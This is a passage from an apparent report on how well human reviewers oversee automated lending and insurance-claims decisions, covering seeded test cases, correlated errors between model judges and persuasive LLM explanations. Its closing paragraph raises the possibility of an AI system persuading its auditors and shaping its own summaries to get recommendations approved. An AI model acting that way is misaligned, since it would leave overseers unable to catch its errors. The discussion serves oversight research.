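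Requiring a reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the software's recommendation takes time, because she has to read every file properly. If she has 400 files to finish in a day, she may type "deny" each time just to unlock the recommendation. The requirement also achieves nothing in a queue that contains only proposed denials, since she already knows what the software recommended. An insurer would have to mix in some requests that the software recommended approving.

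A cheaper option is to hide the recommendation in a random 5% of files from a mixed queue. If a reviewer denies 30% of requests when she can't see the recommendation and 45% when she can, the recommendations are making her stricter. The company would still need to check which of her decisions were right.

### Showing the model's reasons

In the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, disclosing reasons made loan evaluators more selective in their overrides. But reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The EDPS cites a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation.

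A company can make a reason easy to check by linking it to the evidence. For example, "Patient reports numbness" can link to the page of the medical record where the patient supposedly said so. A doctor who opens the link and reads "no numbness" can catch the error in seconds. Without the link, she may assume from the sentence that someone has read the record.

How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the model. With a points scorecard, the calculation is the explanation. Complex models need a second program to estimate which facts mattered, and that estimate can be wrong too.

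### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A company can save review time by sending people only the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle such cases. With abstention, the system withholds its prediction and the loan officer decides alone. With friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag before deciding.

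They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability that an applicant will repay, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 0 when the model is certain either way, and 1 when it gives a 50% chance. If a lender sets the threshold at 0.9, the system treats any prediction between about 32% and 68% as uncertain.

This works for the paper's hypothetical lender, which approves anyone more likely than not to repay. It would work badly for the card issuer in the earlier example, whose cut-off was a 10% risk of default. An applicant at that cut-off has an entropy of only 0.47 and would get no flag, while an applicant with a 50% risk, whom the issuer should plainly refuse, would get one. A lender should instead measure how close an applicant is to its own cut-off.

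Entropy also doesn't show whether an officer could learn anything new about the applicant. The officer probably could if the applicant has a thin credit history, but not if the lender has records of thousands of similar borrowers, half of whom repaid.

#### How a warning can harm the people it should protect

Sargeant and colleagues work through the four things that can happen when a loan officer sees a flagged prediction:

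| Uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuses | She made her own check, or she ignored the flag and passed on the model's bias |
| Low risk | Refuses | She knew something the model did not, or she was prejudiced or distrusted any flagged prediction |
| Low risk | Approves | She confirmed the prediction, or accepted it without thinking |
| High risk | Approves | She supplied facts missing from a thin file, or favoured the applicant |

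They worry most about officers who refuse applicants the model would have approved. The model's predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the training data, so their approvals are flagged more often.

This can do harm even if the officer isn't prejudiced. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply, and the model flags 60 of its approvals for white applicants and 150 for Black applicants. If the officer responds by refusing a third of the flagged applicants, whatever their race, 20 white and 50 Black applicants lose loans the model had approved. Some of those refusals may be right, but if she is only reacting to the colour yellow, they are no better than random.

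Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides either do no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. That paper studied judges who set bail, so it is weaker evidence about lending than they suggest. Loan officers in the studies from China and from Asia's microloan market sometimes improved on the model.

#### Friction or abstention

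Abstention puts applicants with uncertain predictions through a separate process, in which they wait longer and their result depends more on which officer they get. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention would be harder for a lender to justify, because friction is a less restrictive alternative that keeps the prediction and puts everyone through the same process.

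They make a legal argument and did not test either design on loan officers. Abstention might produce better decisions where the officer will interview the applicant anyway, since she would not start from the model's number. A lender could find out by randomly assigning uncertain cases to the two designs and comparing repayment and override rates for each group of applicants. Before using either design, it should check whether the model's probabilities are accurate within each group, because some of the uncertainty may come from a modelling error it can fix.

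Neither design catches mistakes the model makes with high confidence. If the bankruptcy on an applicant's credit report belongs to someone else, the model may predict with near certainty that she will default. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits. A lender that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers should therefore also send them a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

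### Written reasons, minimum times and caseloads

A company can require reviewers to give written reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for overriding it. Sargeant and colleagues say this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. The UK ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, puts more emphasis on overrides. It says companies should log overrides and the reasons for them, but also what reviewers considered in reaching a final decision.

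If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with 400 files a day would spend 200 minutes a day writing reasons. Asking for reasons in only a random 5% of files would cut that to ten minutes. The bigger risk is that she pastes "criteria not met" into every box. The company would do better to ask what fact in the file would have changed her decision, since that is difficult to answer without opening the file.

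A minimum review time is easier to enforce, because the software could keep the "approve" button inactive for, say, 60 seconds. The EDPS says organisations should allow enough time but gives no number, because the time needed varies with the task. It cites research on time pressure in aviation, but no test of a fixed minimum. A reviewer can also look at something else until the button becomes active.

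The records a reviewer opens may matter more than how long the review takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer financial drafts, some with one wrong figure, and let it look up lines in the company's accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. In one of the experiments, it corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which it had looked up a line that exposed the mistake. Human reviewers get tired and misread things, so they would do worse. Still, an insurer that wants its doctors to notice infections would probably gain more from requiring them to open the nursing notes than from timing their reviews.

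The ICO also asks for manageable caseloads. Evidence from the lender in Zhejiang, whose officers contributed less in peak hours, gives some support for capping the number of files per reviewer. But a company that sets a cap must pay for more reviewers or let the software propose fewer denials.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues for rotating reviewers to keep them independent, rather than to reduce fatigue. It draws on the legal scholar Laux's proposal for term limits or rotation in oversight roles, such as auditors and review panels, so that people do not grow too close to the organisation they check. It cites no experiment on whether rotation helps. Training has better support, since research on process control found that people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

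### A blind second review

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the model's recommendation. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" from the sequential form, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first. The parallel form avoids anchoring the second person to a colleague's answer. The laboratory study the EDPS cites on the principle was about corruption, so it is weak evidence about mistakes in loan files.

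The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of the share of errors the first one catches. Suppose she has corrected 20 errors in a sample of files. A second reviewer checks the same files without seeing her corrections and finds 15 errors, 10 of which she also found. This suggests that she detects about 67% of errors. If so, the sample contained about 30 errors, and the two reviewers found 25 of them.

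With only 15 errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 85%. The estimate also assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the other to spot. Both will tend to miss the subtle ones, so the real detection rate is probably lower. Litvak (2026) found this pattern among AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, which is the same kind of error as a summary that leaves out a patient's infection.

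Having a second person re-review a sample of files costs as much per file as the first review, or more if that person is a specialist. Two competent doctors may disagree about a borderline operation, so a third should decide which disagreements were errors. Customers whose files fall outside the sample get no benefit unless the company uses the results to fix the model or retrain its staff. If the sample comes from decisions that have already taken effect, errors may have harmed customers before the re-review finds them.

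### Seeded cases

A company can test a reviewer by adding seeded cases to her queue. It knows in advance which of the automated recommendations in these cases are wrong, so it can count how many she corrects.

#### False guns in airport luggage

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds and learns whether she caught the weapon, and the system records the result. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them. Many countries require the technique. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

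Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third looked unrealistic. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would leave it. Since unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, the 88% probably overstates how well the screeners would find a real bomb.

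The hit rate is still useful for comparing people, because screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in certification tests. But an insurer would be unwise to tell the public that its reviewers catch 88% of errors because they caught 88% of the errors it planted.

#### Seeding a claims queue

An insurer could test its reviewers with old requests that it wrongly denied and later approved on appeal. Independent doctors would confirm that the original file was enough to justify the care. The insurer would change the names and dates, attach the original recommendation to deny, and place the file among real ones. After the reviewer decides, the system would stop the decision before it produces a letter and show her whether she was right.

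If a reviewer catches 30 of 60 seeded errors, her detection rate is 50%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

With *d* = 0.5 and *n* = 60, the formula gives 50% ± 12.7 points, or about 37% to 63%. A colleague who caught 36 of 60 may be no better, because chance alone could easily produce that difference. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the insurer would need about 384 seeds. It could reach that number by pooling results across a whole department, but it would learn less about each person. The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent tests, so 60 copies of the same mistyped code would provide little more information than one.

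A reviewer who overrides everything will catch every seeded error, so the insurer also has to include cases in which the recommendation is correct. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the seeded errors and wrongly changes 3 of 60 correct recommendations, a false override rate of 5%. Because correct recommendations are much more common than wrong ones in real files, even this rate can add more errors than the review removes. In 1,000 real files with 50 errors, she would correct 25 and wrongly change about 48 of the other 950, raising the number of errors from 50 to about 73.

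Three mistakes in 60 are also compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 14%, or between 19 and 133 wrong changes, so the insurer cannot tell from the test whether her review reduces the number of errors. The insurer could narrow that range by seeding many more correct cases, but it would cost less to have a second doctor recheck the roughly 73 files she changed, since these include all of her false overrides. The second doctor can review them blind, mixed with files she left alone. The errors she missed are among more than 900 other files, so seeding is most useful for measuring detection.

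#### Objections to seeding

Reviewers may recognize the seeds from an old policy number or a familiar story, or hear about them from colleagues. To reduce this risk, the insurer can draw on a large pool of real past files and retire each one after use. It should also avoid putting all the seeds among the cases reviewers already check most closely. When the ICO examined recruitment tools, it often saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. A lender that seeds only applications near the cut-off would not find out whether its reviewers neglect low-scoring applications in the same way.

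A seeded denial must never reach a customer, a credit agency or the training data for the company's next model. The simplest protection is to invent the customer, but then the reviewer has nobody to phone. A loan officer who improves on the model by interviewing applicants can't show this on a seeded file unless the lender hires actors to play them. For a claims reviewer, the test could at least count a request for more information as catching the error.

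Reviewing seeded files also takes time away from real ones. If each medical review costs $25, as in the earlier example, 120 seeded files cost $3,000 per reviewer, plus doctors' pay for preparing them. That may be more than the review is worth for $350 blood tests, but it is a small part of the cost of a wrong decision about a nursing stay.

The time reviewers spend on seeded errors has some benefit, because the seeds make errors less rare. If 1% of real recommendations are wrong and the insurer adds enough seeded errors to double that rate, reviewers have more reason to keep looking. Airports insert fake threat images into baggage X-rays largely for this purpose. The measured detection rate therefore applies only while the seeding continues.

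The ICO's toolkit includes "mystery shopping" exercises among its "options to consider". These use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The EDPS recommends simulated anomalies and names threat image projection as a model. Both present these tests as ideas a company might adopt, and neither reports a trial in lending or claims review.

### What a regulator could ask to see

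The EDPS says there is an urgent need for standard measures of how well human oversight works. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes one for AI developers, based on the share of planted flaws that both monitoring software and people miss. For a lender or an insurer, a regulator could start with four figures, each of which a company could manipulate:

| Figure | How a company could improve it without better review | What the regulator could do |
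|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on seeded errors | Plant obvious errors, or warn staff when a test is coming | Supply the seeds, or choose them from past reversals |
| False override rate | Seed only easy correct cases | Include borderline cases, and have outside experts recheck real overrides |
| Distribution of review times | Leave files open on the screen | Compare the times with the pages opened and with seeded results |
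| Reversals on appeal | Uphold more denials, or make appeals harder | Ask for the appeal rate and the results of external reviews |

The detection rate is the most informative of these measures if the company also reports the false override rate and the number of seeds. The company should report review times as a distribution for each type of case, not as an average.

A regulator that relies only on a company's own tests may learn very little. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, required airports to send their threat image results to a national database. In 2016, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some airports had failed to report test data over fiscal years 2009 to 2014. The TSA had also determined that the pass rates from one of its covert tests, in which role players tried to get past screeners, were unreliable.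 According to the GAO's *Aviation Security*, separate covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. An insurance regulator could likewise submit a few of its own test claims each year, with a hospital's cooperation, and compare the results with the insurer's figures.

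## What the evidence implies for human oversight of more capable AI

Some findings about today's reviewers should still hold when the models improve. Heavy caseloads and volume bonuses will weaken a review however accurate the model is. But the benefit of a reviewer catching a given share of errors depends on how often the model is wrong.

### When errors become rare

Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each file. If 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong, she encounters an error about every 3.3 hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, the interval grows to about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

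The next table gives her the detection rate (40%) and false override rate (1%) of the doctor in the earlier examples, and 100,000 files to review:

| Model's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | New mistakes | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 950 | 3,950 |
| 2.4% | 2,400 | 960 | 976 | 2,416 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 999 | 1,059 |

With the best model, her review leaves more than ten times as many errors as the model made. She removes more errors than she adds only if *e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, which means that the model's error rate has to be above

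*f* / (*d* + *f*) = 0.01 / 0.41 ≈ 2.4%

The 40% is probably too high for the last row, because people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. Her false override rate might also fall as she learns to trust the model. But it would have to fall to 0.04%, or one mistake in about 2,500 correct files, for her to break even.

The reviewer makes about 25 new mistakes for each one she corrects, so her review does more good than harm only if a wrong recommendation costs more than about 25 times as much as a false override. The company also pays $25 a file for her time, which comes to $2.5 million for 40 corrections, or $62,500 each.

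Selecting cases better would help too. If software could pick out 1,000 files that contained 60 of the 100 errors, the same doctor would correct 24 errors and add about 9, in 167 hours instead of 16,667. Alternatively, a second doctor could recheck the 1,039 files that the first one changed, without seeing the first doctor's decisions, and the company could keep only the changes both agreed on. If the two doctors made their mistakes independently, this would leave 16 corrections and 10 new mistakes.

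An error rate of 0.1% makes sense only for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a bankruptcy belongs to the applicant. Two doctors may disagree about a borderline hip replacement far more often than once in 1,000 cases, so at a rate that low, an "error" may just mean that another doctor would have decided differently.

### Checking work the reviewer could not do

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight has a basic mismatch of skills. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which Green says is harder than making them.

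This is too strong as a general rule. A doctor can confirm in seconds that page 14 of a medical record mentions numbness, even if she would not have had time to find that page herself. She would catch an invented symptom that way, but might easily miss a relevant one that the model left out. No officer at the lender in Zhejiang could check how its AI weighed thousands of variables.

Reviewers may not do even a partial check of the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in studies of people using language models to find information, links to sources can reduce overreliance, but few people inspect the evidence behind the links.

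Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning from a European Parliament opinion, issued during the drafting of the AI Act, that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. A claims doctor who has only read records with a model's recommendation attached may never learn to assess a record without one.

### Explanations that persuade

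A scorecard gives the reviewer a number and perhaps a few reasons, while a language model can write several fluent paragraphs in favour of a denial, whether or not the denial is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive such models are. The preprint, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, covers 18,978 text conversations in which a person or a model tried to persuade a member of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.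 Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and a model raised them by 21.3 pence.

The models seem to have won because they provided so much information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When restricted to human speed and message length, a model made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

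Reviewing a file differs greatly from arguing with a stranger about politics. A reviewer has training and the record in front of her, and the researchers had told the models to persuade. Most of the effect on opinions had also faded when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, but that would not help a patient whose reviewer signs the denial the same day. The finding about volume is probably the most useful for file review. If a reviewer needs a minute to check each claim the model makes, she can check only ten of 37 in ten minutes. An insurer could limit the model's explanation to the few facts that decided the case.

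*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to lending. 320 people used tables of facts about individuals to predict whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a now old OpenAI model, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation. People followed the model more often when they had an explanation, whether its prediction was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

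#### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them a model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

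| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Only the format with arguments both for and against clearly moved the two acceptance rates in opposite directions. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference between 58% and 47% could be due to chance. The paper's claim that one-sided explanations increase false trust also depends on how one measures false trust. Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers when people saw no explanation.

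Even when given both sides of the argument, participants rejected about a third of the correct answers. A reviewer who overrode correct decisions that often would make an accurate model's output much worse.

Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the US law school entrance test. People who saw only the model's prediction recovered from 27.5% of its errors, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its explanation. Those who saw explanations also agreed with correct predictions more often. The results probably differ partly because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a physics problem requires knowledge she may lack. If so, an explanation of a claims decision would help most when it cites facts in the file, and least when it rests on a medical judgment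 the reviewer could not make herself.

A good record may make a later error more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models became more persuasive after being helpful, but human advisers did not.

### Approving a summary of many steps

An AI agent can do a lot before anyone looks at its work. On a single health claim, it might request records, read them, write to the surgeon's office, apply the policy and draft a letter. Suppose it takes 50 steps and gets each one wrong 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one error in the case is

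1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Although the agent rarely gets a step wrong, a case it handles is about as likely to contain a mistake as one handled by the 5% model. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own errors. A good agent would fix some of its errors, and others would not affect the outcome.

A reviewer who has ten minutes to check 50 steps has 12 seconds for each. She is more likely to read a summary, as the employee who approves payouts in Allianz's Project Nemo does, and one of the agents will have written it. If an agent missed the patient's infection at an early step, every later step can be correct and the summary will still be wrong.

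A company that uses an AI agent to process claims could require approval before the agent does anything that is hard to undo, and give the reviewer a log of which records the agent opened. But an agent that finishes a claim in five minutes is much less useful if it has to wait for a person three times. The company will be tempted to combine the approvals into one at the end, when the reviewer has the most to check and the least chance to see how the agent reached its answer.

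### A second model as reviewer

A company could have a second model check the first. The second model can read every page of every file without tiring, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would have given 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model was used to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. An insurer that uses a second model to measure its claims model's error rate could therefore underestimate that rate.

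Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with an average correlation *ρ*, the paper estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as

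*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

so the three models provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

To see what this would mean for review, suppose that two models each decide the same 1,000 cases, with two possible answers, and each is right 92% of the time:

| | If errors were independent | With a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 6 | 48 |
| Only the first wrong | 74 | 32 |
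| Only the second wrong | 74 | 32 |
| Both right | 846 | 888 |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would flag 92% of the first one's mistakes. With the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured, it flags about 40%, much like the doctor in the earlier examples.

A second model could still be valuable for choosing which files people review. The two models disagree on about 65 cases, and the first is wrong in half of those, compared with one in twelve of all cases. A reviewer's skill is therefore worth paying for again if she reviews only the disagreements. However, she would never see the 48 cases in which both models are wrong, so the company would also need to send her a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

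Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can indicate when a recommendation is wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which of a language model's analyses to show to people predicting incomes and reoffending. It chose analyses that contradicted the original recommendation more often when that recommendation was wrong.

A weaker second model might add more independent evidence than another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small, less accurate ones raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident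 errors of a model built specifically for grading.

None of these tests used loan or claims files, and some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. An insurer might get a more independent check by giving the second model different records, such as the nursing notes, than by buying it from a different company.

Mistakes that models share also affect customers who apply elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same type of job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but if lenders' models shared mistakes in the same way, someone wrongly refused by one bank could not count on the next bank to correct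 the mistake.

### Whether the law should require a person

Green surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight. He concludes that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that requiring it does further harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change one, he argues, the court should have asked whether it was good enough, and the judge's discretion does not settle that question.

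Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to publish a justification before using an algorithm, including experimental evidence that staff can do the checks it plans to give them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright. He would let the algorithm decide where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. In most other cases, people would decide alone by default until research shows that an algorithm helps them.

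That default could be expensive in lending, because at the large US car lender, the program did better than underwriters who decided alone. Green's claim that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms also fits poorly with the evidence on trade creditors and loan evaluators, who improved on a model when they had the right information. Green was writing about government, and private insurers don't need a city council's approval for their software. However, a state insurance regulator could demand the same evidence before an insurer uses it.

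#### Reasons other than accuracy

Others defend human involvement even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, describe it as a "normative and political choice" that would remain open even if software could do all the oversight. They argue that besides correcting errors, a human overseer can be held responsible, which an AI system cannot, and can respond with empathy. They give the example of a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing, learns that he looks after his siblings, and extends his deadlines.

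A person's dignity and ability to contest a decision matter in credit and insurance too. A man whose nursing coverage is about to end may reasonably want to explain his situation to someone who can change the decision, and may feel wronged if there is no such person, even if the decision is correct.

These are good reasons to have a person listen to those affected by a decision, but they give little support for having a person only sign off on it. A medical director who denies claims in batches shows patients no empathy and gives them no chance to explain, and if she is a liability sink, the accountability is misplaced. The teacher in the example helped because she talked to the student, and few file reviewers ever talk to the people whose cases they review.

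Giving a hearing to customers who ask for one would also cost much less than reviewing everyone's file. If 1,000 of 100,000 customers objected, ten minutes each would take 167 hours, so the company could give each of them an hour instead. However, many people with a good case never object. A more accurate model therefore weakens the argument for checking every file, but not for giving customers a right to be heard.

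#### Regulating results

A regulator could instead leave the method to the company and regulate its results. It could set a maximum rate of wrong denials, have independent doctors check a random sample, and fine any insurer that exceeds the limit. If the doctors found no errors in 3,000 denials, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. At $25 a file, the sample would cost $75,000, compared with $2.5 million to review 100,000 files.

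This would be a big change, since neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the UK's test of meaningful involvement sets a limit on errors. The advantage is that an insurer could not comply by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

Regulating results works only where experts can agree on what the right decision was. It works poorly for refused loans, because no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An insurer could meet a limit on wrong denials by approving care that patients do not need, so the regulator would have to count wrong approvals as well. A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group, such as patients with a rare disease. Even if 99.9% of denials were correct, a patient who was wrongly denied would still need a way to appeal.

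### Where credit and claims are a poor guide

Lending and insurance are easier to oversee than many of the tasks people may give to more capable AI. Approved loans end in repayment or default, and appeals leave a record, so a company eventually learns about some of its model's mistakes. If an AI system writes software or plans research, a mistake may stay hidden for years. Test cases with deliberate errors could still measure whether reviewers catch known kinds of error, but not whether they catch kinds nobody has thought of.

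Loan and claims files are mostly independent of one another, so wrongly denying one patient's blood test does not affect the next patient's claim. But if an AI agent changes a database that other programs rely on, a single careless approval can lead to thousands of further errors.

Most mistakes in credit and claims decisions can be at least partly corrected. The bank can approve the loan a month later, and the insurer can pay the bill. An exception is a patient who goes home too early and has a fall. A severe, irreversible error may well do more than 25 times as much harm as a false override, and reviewing every case can then be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.1%. But a reviewer who catches 40 of 100 such errors still misses 60. If each error does 1,000 times as much harm as a false override, then at that error rate accepting every recommendation would do about as much harm as rejecting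 them all, which is an argument for not using the system until it is safer.

The models that loan and claims reviewers checked were sometimes wrong, but none tried to mislead them or get its recommendations approved. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system whose goals conflict with its overseers' could use persuasion on the people who audit it. The detection rates in the loan and claims studies may therefore be too optimistic for a system that chooses what to put in its own summary.
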